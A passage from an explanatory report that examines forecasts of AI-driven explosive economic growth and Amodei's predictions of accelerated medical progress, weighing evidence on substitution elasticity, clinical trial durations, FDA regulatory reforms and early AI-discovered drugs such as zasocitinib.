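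Their model also shows which assumption matters most. While the division of income between machines and people is stable, output per person grows at roughly

(people's own yearly improvement) + x / (1 − σ)

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. In private business x has averaged 1.7%, and in computers, the fastest of the industries they studied, 4.2%. Growth of 30% a year would need an x of about 18% at σ = 0.3. At σ = 0 it would need about 26%, and at σ = 0.5 about 13%. The uncertainty about σ therefore changes the requirement by a factor of two, while x would have to rise about tenfold from its historical level.

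This supports the objection in Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones. Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and that the real disagreement is about when general-purpose robots will match people. He expects them to do so around 2030 and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. His evidence is mostly AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests, which he assumes will carry over to physical work. The argument about σ is sound, but the date depends on that assumption.

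### If people must still do one task in twenty

In reply to the bottleneck argument, Binder argues that a few human tasks would limit growth less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. He expects that somebody will probably have automated the last tasks too by then.

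Twentyfold growth is 4.3 doublings. At Binder's rates, after accounting for construction delays, that would take five to ten years, depending on how much people consumed.

The reply depends on whether the freed workers can do the remaining task. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, gives formulas for both cases. Suppose people do a share h of the tasks and machines do the rest in unlimited amounts. If all tasks are alike and the freed workers move to the human tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)). If they cannot move, the factor is (1/h)^(σ/(1−σ)). The first factor is 1/h times the second, so if people are left with one task in 20, output is 20 times as large when workers can move as when they cannot.

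| σ | Increase if freed workers cannot move | Increase if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | none | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.7 | about 1,100 times | about 22,000 times |

Binder's twentyfold gain matches the top row with movement. This fits his input-output tables, which assume fixed proportions. Without movement, the same row shows no gain. The largest numbers deserve little trust because they assume unlimited machine output. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times as much input as people now supply, output could rise at most tenfold.

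How many workers could move depends on the task. A former lorry driver could probably learn to carry or inspect things in a few weeks. If the last task were repairing high-voltage equipment, training would take years, and some people would never qualify. If half the workforce could learn the job, output in Binder's example could rise to at most ten times today's level, or 3.3 doublings.

The effect of bottlenecks also depends on which tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades are calming a patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Only the rewiring is clearly something a growing industrial sector needs. Binder accepts that cost disease is real but replies that expensive babysitting would not stop factories from multiplying. He is right about physical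 output, but GDP also counts babysitting. If people spent most of their income on services provided by people, GDP could grow slowly while the output of steel and robots grew quickly.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu's figure comes from a much simpler calculation, which leaves out new inventions and self-reproducing industry. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about small improvements:

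gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on them

He explains the inputs in a column, *Don't Believe the AI Hype*, carried by nhac.vn. Studies of ChatGPT in simple writing tasks and of AI assistants in customer service suggest that AI cuts labour costs by 27% on the tasks it helps with. Labour is only part of the cost, so the overall saving is 14.4%. He estimates that AI will affect about 4.6% of tasks, which gives

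0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years, less than 0.07% a year. The first draft, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reported, had 0.71%, and below 0.55% after an allowance for tasks that AI would find harder to learn. These figures are for productivity. Output could rise a little more if firms also invested in AI, which may explain the 1% that Binder quotes.

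Acemoglu holds AI's abilities fixed by taking the cost saving from tools he calls "currently available" and applying it to a whole decade. The 4.6% figure also depends on AI's abilities, since better AI could do more tasks at a profit. If AI halved costs on 40% of tasks, the same formula would give a 20% gain over the decade, or about 1.8% a year, although the formula is less accurate for changes that large.

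Other economists get different answers even without assuming AGI. Jones and Tonetti cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* argues that he leaves out the most important channels, such as faster research.

### How long adoption takes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption will be slow even if AI keeps improving. They expect AI to change the economy as much as electricity did, but over decades. AI researchers can improve a model in months, while organisations need much longer to learn where they can trust it, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge and more and more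 jobs to consist of supervising AI.

Their historical case is the electrification of factories. A factory in the 1880s typically had one steam engine, which drove all the machines through overhead shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the building around the flow of work and changed how people worked. That took about 40 years. In his talk, Jones gives 50 years for both electricity and computers, and adds that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 desert race that made them famous.

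Slow adoption lowers the growth rate without reducing the final gain. If output rises tenfold, it grows 26% a year when the rise takes ten years and 5.9% a year when it takes forty.

Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, because firms could give them existing jobs. That is plausible for his main estimate, which keeps the production methods of 2017. It does not support his faster estimate, which gets its extra speed from redesigning factories around robots. Redesigning factories around electricity took a long time.

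Erdil and Besiroglu reply that past technologies such as electricity are a poor guide, because AI that could replace workers would end the labour shortage that electricity left in place. This is a strong reply if AI can replace nearly all labour, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that firms will let it do so quickly.

They also argue that most of the gains from automation come from the last few tasks. With σ = 0.3 and workers free to move, cutting the human share of tasks from 100% to 99% raises output by 1.4%. Going from 10% to 9% raises it by 16%, and from 2% to 1% by about 170%. If machines took over one percentage point of all tasks every year, growth would start slowly and eventually explode. In Jones and Tonetti's data, however, machines have taken over a roughly constant share of the remaining tasks each year, about 2%. At that rate, automating the last tasks takes a very long time, and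 growth stays steady.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict

Erdil and Besiroglu, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, present three arguments for explosive growth. One is that more output would pay for more research, which would raise output again. In their model, growth accelerates if the returns to research and to physical inputs sum to more than one. The return to research in the US is estimated at 0.32, so growth would accelerate if a 1% increase in all physical inputs, including AI workers, raised output by more than 0.68%. One would normally expect it to raise output by nearly 1%.

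Another argument for explosive growth does not depend on new ideas. If the computing needed to replace one worker costs $15,000, an economy that saves 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year by adding AI workers. The $15,000 figure is based on Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match the human brain, which Binder also uses, so the two results are not independent. At the high end of Carlsmith's range, the computing would cost ten times as much, and explosive growth would be unlikely at 2023 prices. The calculation also leaves out robots. The remaining argument is that automating most tasks would produce a large one-off gain.

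They then consider nine objections and judge each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. They take regulation, slow automation, unreliable AI and shortages of land or energy more seriously than physical limits or a preference for human service. On regulation, they point out that Britain banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers defeated the ban. This is evidence that people can get around bans, but not that adoption is fast.

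They put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50% if AGI arrives, and call anything below 20% unreasonably low. Each of the nine objections is unlikely to succeed, but the small risks add up. In a made-up example, if five independent objections each had a 13% chance of succeeding, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one did. They think the real objections are related, which makes the combined risk smaller than if they were independent.

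### What anyone has measured

Growth of 30% a year for a decade multiplies output by 13.8. The table gives the lowest σ at which automation alone could produce that increase, again assuming unlimited machine output.

| Share of tasks left to people | Lowest σ if freed workers can move | Lowest σ if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | any value | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Someone who expects explosive growth must therefore show either that σ is around 0.5 or higher, or that very few tasks will still need people and workers can move into them. A sceptic must show that σ is low and that either many tasks will still need people or workers cannot move into the ones that do. A sceptic can also argue, without relying on σ, that automation will take many decades.

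Published estimates of σ fall on both sides of these thresholds, but they measure how firms substitute machines for workers, not substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US and use it as a guide to substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that found an average of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that all such figures are too high for tasks, because when machines become cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks already mechanised, which reflects σ, and also give them new tasks, which does not.

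Jones and Tonetti seem right about this, but it gives them only an upper limit on σ, and they chose the value of 0.3 rather than measuring it. The estimates also come from modest changes in prices and wages, while the forecasts concern tasks that become almost free. Computing is one of the few cases in which a price collapsed, and the falling income share of computers suggests that σ is below one there, but it doesn't show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7.

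## The argument that AI will compress decades of medical progress

Amodei also expects bottlenecks. He writes that science may gain little from more intelligence when something else is scarce, just as an air force without planes gains little from more pilots. He still concludes that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. That conclusion depends on where progress in biology comes from and why drug trials are slow.

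### Amodei's reasoning

Amodei believes that a very small number of discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or altering them precisely. His examples include gene editing with CRISPR, genome sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram immune cells to attack a cancer. He guesses that biologists make about one such discovery a year.

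He then argues that a shortage of talent limits the rate. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Successful projects were often small and neglected, so money doesn't seem to have been decisive.

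He thinks most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI researchers could pursue many at once. If they raised the rate from one discovery a year to ten, they would make a hundred in a decade. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into a single year, because researchers must see how one experiment turns out before they design the next. But he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, an average of at least 100 years of progress per year. These views are consistent if experiments impose a fixed delay, after which many results could arrive together.

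Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
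- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. The legal requirements for clinical trials are one of his examples.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

### How well the premises hold up

Hindsight weakens the evidence about talent. Somebody could have had the CRISPR idea earlier, but a cleverer biologist wouldn't necessarily have picked CRISPR out from all the other odd features of bacteria. Repeated success may also come partly from the money, staff and equipment that a scientist's first success brought.

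Speeding up progress tenfold also requires more than a tenfold rise in major discoveries. If these discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, ten times as many discoveries would make progress 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast. That is 55 years of progress in a decade, near the bottom of Amodei's range. He would reply that AI will speed up the other half too, because he imagines it doing nearly everything biologists do, including planning experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out.

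In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a November 2024 reply to Amodei, Niko McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but thinks slow experiments and poor data hold biology back. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. Biologists often cannot predict even simple results, such as whether a plant gene will make a working protein in a bacterium. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the others seemed entirely normal.

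Small practical problems take time too. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling an experiment. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for. Costs matter as well. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not dropped since 2020.

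McCarty's examples weaken the claim that talent determines the pace of research, but they do not refute it. Fifty rounds of week-long experiments take about a year no matter who runs them, but a better researcher might need only ten rounds and finish in ten weeks. Nobody knows how many rounds a very capable AI could skip, and the Akt1 mice suggest that it would often have to run the experiment to find out. McCarty also describes ways to shorten each round, such as using a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles in 9.4 minutes instead of the usual laboratory species, which takes 20. He expects AI to help with such improvements, but he thinks biologists need better experiments and data before anyone can build an AI that simulates a whole cell.

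Other critics disagree about whether Amodei's forecast is too fast or too slow. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), expects slower progress because he thinks laws, institutions and human failings will get in the way more than Amodei allows. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stop at the level of the best humans. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably keep getting smarter, but that each gain will matter less once other things limit progress.

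### The predictions for particular diseases

Amodei bases several of his predictions on past trends. He writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and that most cancer would therefore disappear this century anyway. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100. The 95% cut that he thinks possible would take about 150 years at that rate, so compressing a century of progress would not be enough to reach it. He hopes for drugs that stop tumours when they first form and for treatments fitted to the genome of each cancer. He expects some rare cancers to persist.

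His prediction about infectious disease has better support, because vaccines and drugs have already defeated several infections. McCarty cites lenacapavir, an HIV drug given once every six months, which protected every participant who received it in a trial of 5,300 women in South Africa and Uganda. But an effective product does not end a disease by itself. As Amodei told Patel, health workers are still trying to eradicate polio about 50 years after a vaccine became available. He expects reliable prevention and treatment, but says worldwide eradication will also depend on poverty and inequality.

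Alzheimer's disease is a harder case because scientists do not know what causes it. Amodei thinks better measuring tools will reveal the cause and that prevention may then be fairly simple. He is less hopeful about repairing brains that the disease has already damaged. Because there is no trend to extrapolate, his prediction about Alzheimer's depends almost entirely on his general argument about tools.

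His evidence for a lifespan of 150 years is weaker still. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, and he suggests that another century of progress could double it again. He acknowledges that most of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, which is a different problem from slowing old age. He notes that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, but even a 50% gain on 75 years would give only about 113. Nobody could confirm the prediction within ten years, since a person aged 80 today would not turn 150 for another 70 years.

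### What happens in a clinical trial

A new drug normally goes through three phases of testing in people. Phase I checks safety and finds a tolerable dose in a small group. Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group, to confirm that it works and to find less common side effects. As a rough guide, Phase I takes several months, Phase II up to two years and Phase III one to four years. Companies also need time between phases to analyse results, raise money and obtain permission for the next trial. Amodei writes in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to pass through the whole regulatory process in the US or Europe.

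According to Ruxandra Teslo in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, about 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed, and the average success rate in Phase III is 57.8%. These figures imply that about 17% (0.10 / 0.578) get through the first two phases, if we ignore the few that regulators reject after Phase III.

The length of a single trial is roughly:

preparation + recruitment + follow-up + analysis and review

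Preparation includes writing the plan, obtaining approvals and signing up hospitals. Recruitment time depends on how many patients the trial needs. If ten hospitals each enrol four patients a month, finding 1,000 patients takes 25 months. During follow-up, doctors wait to see what happens to the patients. AI can already help draft documents, choose hospitals and match patients to trials, but Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, expects these uses to make only a small difference without deep regulatory reform.

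### Whether better drugs would pass faster

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug that worked very well would need a smaller study and could use faster routes to approval. In 2024 he thought delays of about a year from start to finish were compatible with his forecast.

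Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even a drug that is certain to work needs patients, hospitals, time to take effect and a regulator's approval. She quotes Amodei as telling Patel that trials would take one year. In the transcript, Patel raises one year as a hypothetical, and Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Her objection still applies to him because the 2024 essay mentions a figure of about a year.

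Statistics support Amodei on the size of trials. For a trial that compares average scores, such as blood pressure, in two equal groups, the usual rule is:

patients per group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the difference the drug makes, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between patients). The rule gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the conventional threshold of significance. If d is 0.2, each group needs 400 patients. If d is 0.4, it needs 100, and at 0.8 only 25. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter, so recruitment that would have taken 25 months would take about six. Teslo is therefore wrong to suggest that a drug's quality has little to do with how long its trial takes.

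When a trial counts outcomes such as fractures or infections, the number of patients matters less than the number of outcomes:

outcomes needed ≈ 31.4 / (ln h)²

In this formula, h is the risk with the new drug divided by the risk in the comparison group. The examples below use invented risks. A person-year is one person followed for one year.

| Example | Yearly risk in comparison group | Reduction in risk | Outcomes needed | Person-years needed |
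|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak bone drug against placebo | 2% | 20% | 630 | 35,000 |
| Strong bone drug against placebo | 2% | 50% | 65 | 4,400 |
| Strong bone drug against a good existing drug | 0.8% | 50% | 65 | 11,000 |
| Vaccine in an epidemic | 10% | 50% | 65 | 870 |

A strong drug needs an eighth as many person-years as a weak one. A company could reach 4,400 person-years by following about 1,500 women for three years or 8,800 women for six months. The shorter trial would work only if the drug protected bones within six months, and recruiting the extra women would take up some of the time saved. The third row shows that better drugs take longer to test as medicine improves, because patients in the comparison group have fewer fractures once a good treatment exists.

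Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can reproduce it unusually well in rats by removing their ovaries, and drugs that work in the rats usually work in women. As a result, 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed. But fractures are infrequent and have many causes besides weak bones, so these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

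The example shows that a reliable prediction of success does not shorten a trial. It is weaker evidence about Amodei's claim, because a drug can be very likely to work and still have a modest effect. Drugs that make a fairly small difference would be expected to need trials this large, 30,000 person-years or more. A drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need a much smaller trial.

Unlike osteoporosis drugs, the COVID-19 vaccines could be tested quickly, because they worked very well and within weeks, and volunteers were constantly catching the infection. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Few chronic diseases allow such fast trials. The makers of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's would have to give it to people who are still healthy, then wait for people in the comparison group to fall ill.

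Trials must also be large enough to detect rare side effects, however well the drug works. About 3,000 people must take a drug to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. Merck spent 12 years developing the bone drug odanacatib and enrolled more than 16,000 women, according to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, an article from the US policy institute IFP. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it after a later analysis found a higher risk of stroke. Amodei also expects AI to make drugs safer, but regulators would still want evidence from tests in people.

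Some readers thought that Teslo was arguing about the wrong kind of AI. One wrote in the comments at Asimov Press, her publisher, that an AI smarter than the best researchers might invent much faster ways to test drugs, such as accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's cells. If every patient with a chronic disease were healthy after a few months, the reader added, nobody would demand a 15-year study. That seems right for a cure with visible effects, but it does not help with prevention, where treated and untreated people look the same for years. Building or checking simulations good enough to replace trials would also require a lot of human data. Teslo points out that such data come mostly from trials, so slow trials would slow the AI down too.

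### How much sooner patients would get a drug

Anthropic claimed that a new model could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. The lawyer Wendy Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi responded in August 2026 in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*. They wrote that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from idea to pharmacy. Speeding up the whole process tenfold would cut that to little more than a year, but they expect testing and approval to limit how much time is saved.

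Amodei's figure of 7 to 8 years for trials and review leaves about 2.5 years for discovery on a ten-year path and about 7.5 years on a fifteen-year path. The table applies the limit from Amdahl's law to both paths, assuming that trials and review take 7.5 years.

| What changes | Ten-year path | Fifteen-year path |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery is ten times faster | 7.75 years (1.3 times faster) | 8.25 years (1.8 times faster) |
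| Trials and review also take half as long | 4 years (2.5 times) | 4.5 years (3.3 times) |
| Trials and review take one year | 1.25 years (8 times) | 1.75 years (8.6 times) |

Faster discovery alone does not double the speed. In the last row, cutting trials and review to one year accounts for about three-quarters of the time saved on the ten-year path and about half on the fifteen-year path. The medical forecast therefore depends as much on that assumption as on the argument about major discoveries.

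Many new drugs could still arrive eventually, even after a long delay. If better design raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of candidates would produce five times as many approved drugs. Companies could test many drugs at once, but the first new ones would reach patients about eight years after powerful AI arrived. Amodei's window of 5 to 10 years would then include only the earliest of them, even if his estimate of the eventual number was correct.

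The delay does the most harm when researchers have to learn from failure. Amodei assumes a treatment may need "a few tries". Three tries in a row would take three years if each trial programme took one year, but more than 22 years at today's pace. Finding a treatment for a disease like Alzheimer's, whose cause is unknown, is more likely to take several tries than preventing an infection for which scientists already know how to make a vaccine.

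Money limits the number of drugs that companies can test at once. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* describes how Ben Liu, who runs the drug company Formation Bio, offered a promising candidate to a large firm, which said it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. McCarty thinks such costs would be well worth it if AI could identify drugs that work. That is plausible for a drug that is almost certain to succeed, but the osteoporosis trials show that companies may decline to invest even when the odds are good.

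Trial length also affects which diseases attract investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found 112% more private investment in blood cancers than in solid tumours. Blood cancer drugs had shorter trials because regulators usually accepted early measurements. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. AI that produced better drugs without shortening trials would therefore tend to help with fast-moving diseases first and ageing last.

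### Measuring something sooner than the outcome

Researchers can shorten follow-up by using a surrogate endpoint, a biological measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In a cancer trial, they might measure blood counts instead of survival. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 based on blood counts, and national death rates from the disease later fell sharply.

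A surrogate can also mislead. In the 1990s a trial found that fluoride made bones denser but did not prevent fractures. The treated bone was more brittle. After that, regulators were reluctant to accept bone density as a substitute for fractures.

In 2013 a group of academics set out to show that bone density was a good surrogate for fractures in trials of most other osteoporosis drugs. Doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s, and the data the group needed already existed in old trials. According to IFP, the group still spent years persuading companies to share data from about 50 trials with more than 150,000 participants, on a total budget of about $2 million. Its analysis was ready by 2018 and found that gains in bone density predicted the reduction in fractures fairly well, but seven more years of regulatory review followed.

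The FDA (2025) accepted the measure on 19 December 2025. Companies can now use the change in hip bone density after 24 months in place of fractures, which take two to five years to measure. IFP had estimated that such trials would need only 500 to 1,000 patients and less than 18 months. The number of patients may prove right, but the trials can't finish in under 18 months if bone density is measured at 24. The reform will save far more money than time. It also leaves less evidence about safety. If 500 people take a drug, the chance of seeing even one case of a one-in-a-thousand side effect is about 39%.

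AI could help find new surrogates, and Amodei thinks a reliable measure of ageing may be what lifespan research needs most. But AI would have done little to speed up the bone-density case, where most of the delay came from negotiation and review. Researchers would also have to show that a new measure of ageing predicts how long people live, which requires data on people who took a treatment and when they died. IFP suggests that validating a newly discovered marker could take several decades under the present system.

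When a reader worried that relying on surrogates would let companies sell drugs that improve a measurement but not health, Teslo answered that she would tolerate some less effective drugs in return for more drugs overall. This trade-off is easier to defend when a disease has no good treatment than when patients might give up a drug that works.

### Changes to the rules

Teslo's own proposal starts with early trials. In Australia, most can begin once an ethics committee of scientists and doctors has approved them and the company has notified the national regulator. In the US, a company usually needs an ethics board's approval and must also submit an application to the FDA. Teslo writes that Australian hospitals can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as US hospitals, though her evidence is informal interviews with people in the industry. The Australian system shortens preparation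 and lets researchers learn from early trials sooner, but it would not shorten the follow-up in a Phase III trial.

Amodei now puts more weight on reform than he did in 2024. He warns that without it AI will "simply jam or overload" the approval system. He wants regulators to decide in advance what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of a drug's toxicity or best dose. He also suggests synthetic control arms, which replace some placebo patients with existing data. This brings him closer to Teslo, although he still expects some trials of drugs with larger effects to be shorter even if the rules don't change.

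In February 2026 the FDA said that one large trial plus supporting evidence would normally be enough for approval, where it had traditionally relied on two trials. Martin Makary, the agency's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for biological products, announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). They put the cost of each such trial at $30 million to $150 million.

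The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials will probably save less time than money, because a company that would have run two trials side by side still has to finish one. For many drugs, nothing will change. AJMC, a medical news outlet, notes that drugs for cancer and rare diseases already won approval more often on a single trial, so the new rule mainly affects drugs for common diseases. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *It's Official* called the change "more evolution than revolution". Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

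The second trial protected patients from useless drugs that passed the first by luck. By Prasad and Makary's figures, a useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. If AI sent 1,000 useless candidates into Phase III, about 25 would pass a single trial, but probably no more than one would pass two. Prasad and Makary reply that modern companies understand how their drugs work and seldom test useless ones, and that the supporting evidence provides another check. Their argument is stronger if AI improves the average candidate than if it only increases the number of candidates.

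They also say that the FDA may still require further trials when a trial measures a drug's effect on a surrogate. A company that used bone density to shorten its trial might therefore have to run a second one, which would reduce the benefit of combining the two reforms.

A few days later the FDA proposed separate rules for treatments made for individual patients. These treatments have too few patients for an ordinary Phase III trial, and a good explanation of how they work may be among the best evidence available. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the proposal as draft guidance, so it is not yet final.

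Epstein and Niazi argue that the evidence a drug needs should depend on the uncertainty that remains about it. For a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory comparisons can sometimes resolve that uncertainty, so a large trial adds little. For a new Alzheimer's drug aimed at a mechanism untested in people, they think nothing can replace a real trial.

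## The record so far of drugs found with AI and of AI in care

Several drugs developed with the help of AI have gone through trials in people. As of November 2026, the FDA had approved none of them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The first approval could come within months or not until around 2030, depending on what counts as an AI drug.

### What "AI-discovered" means

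AI can help researchers choose a drug's target, usually a protein in the body that the drug will block or activate. It can also help them design a molecule that acts on the target and predict how the molecule will behave, for instance whether it will harm the liver. For an existing drug, AI can suggest a new disease that the drug might treat. There is no agreed threshold for how much of this work AI must do before a drug counts as "AI-discovered". Three late-stage drugs show the range of AI use that the label can cover.

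| Drug and disease | What AI contributed | Target | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, for scarring of the lungs | Chose the target and designed the molecule | New | Phase III |
| GB-0895, for severe asthma | Helped to improve an antibody | Already known | Phase III |
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Machine learning, alongside physics simulation | Already known | FDA review |

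If AI must find both the target and the molecule, only rentosertib counts as a drug found with AI, and its Phase III results are due in late 2029. A broader definition that accepts any substantial use of machine learning would also include zasocitinib, which could win approval by March 2027.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is a pill that blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. The US company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it using physics-based simulation and machine learning. The simulation uses the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule should bind to a protein, while machine learning finds patterns in data on earlier molecules. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus combined the two to assess more than 13,000 compounds.

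Much of the design work seems to have relied on physics-based software. According to an account on the website Extrapolations, the team used it from the first promising compounds through to the final refinements. The software came from Schrödinger, which co-founded Nimbus in 2009, as BioPharma Dive notes. Nimbus describes itself in LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) as a company that adopts other people's technologies, from physics-based design to machine learning and coding agents.

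Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug" for a molecule that dates from 2020, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The Japanese company Takeda, which bought the drug for $4 billion upfront, gives AI more credit. Its programme lead, Graham Heap, told Dermatology Times that AI can "massively increase" the number of compounds researchers design and screen. Some headlines go further, such as BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Tummino's view deserves more weight than the headlines, because his company did the work and would gain publicity from the AI label.

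The drug itself works well. Takeda tested it against a placebo and apremilast, an existing pill, in two Phase III trials with 1,801 participants in 21 countries. The company published the skin-clearance results, and an earlier announcement, Takeda (2026), gave the side-effect rates.

| Result by week 16 | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin, first trial | 71% | 32% | 11% |
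| Clear or almost clear skin, second trial | 69% | 30% | 13% |
| Any adverse event, both trials | 62.1% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Serious adverse event, both trials | 3.0% | 1.5% | under 1% |

Takeda describes the drug as generally well tolerated, although serious adverse events were about twice as common as with apremilast. The FDA accepted the application in September 2026 for priority review, a faster track. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected decision date.

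Approval would show that the drug is safe and effective enough to sell, but not that AI made it so. Researchers already knew that blocking TYK2 could treat psoriasis, and the FDA had approved another TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, in 2022. A rival pill from Alumis also succeeded in Phase III. BioWorld's *Alumis stock takes flight on psoriasis phase III data* (2026) reports that 59% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin at week 16. The two companies ran separate trials, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but much of the success probably comes from the target. It is easier to credit computation with the quality of the molecule. Takeda says that in laboratory tests zasocitinib was more than a million times as selective for TYK2 as for related enzymes, and it beat Sotyktu when Takeda compared them directly.

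Zasocitinib is also a test of Amodei's argument that very effective drugs need smaller trials. With a difference this large, about ten patients per group would usually be enough to show that the drug beats a placebo, and about thirty to show that it beats apremilast. Takeda still submitted data on nearly 3,000 patients, presumably in large part to look for less common side effects. If the FDA approves the drug in March, that will be about seven years after the compound was identified.

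### How often AI drugs succeed in trials

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the first count of successes and failures. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, according to the review *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. Their broad definition included new small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines, but also existing drugs AI had matched to new diseases and compounds aimed at targets AI had found.

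Only some of the 75 had results. The table adds 95% intervals, which give the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with each count.

| Phase | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% |

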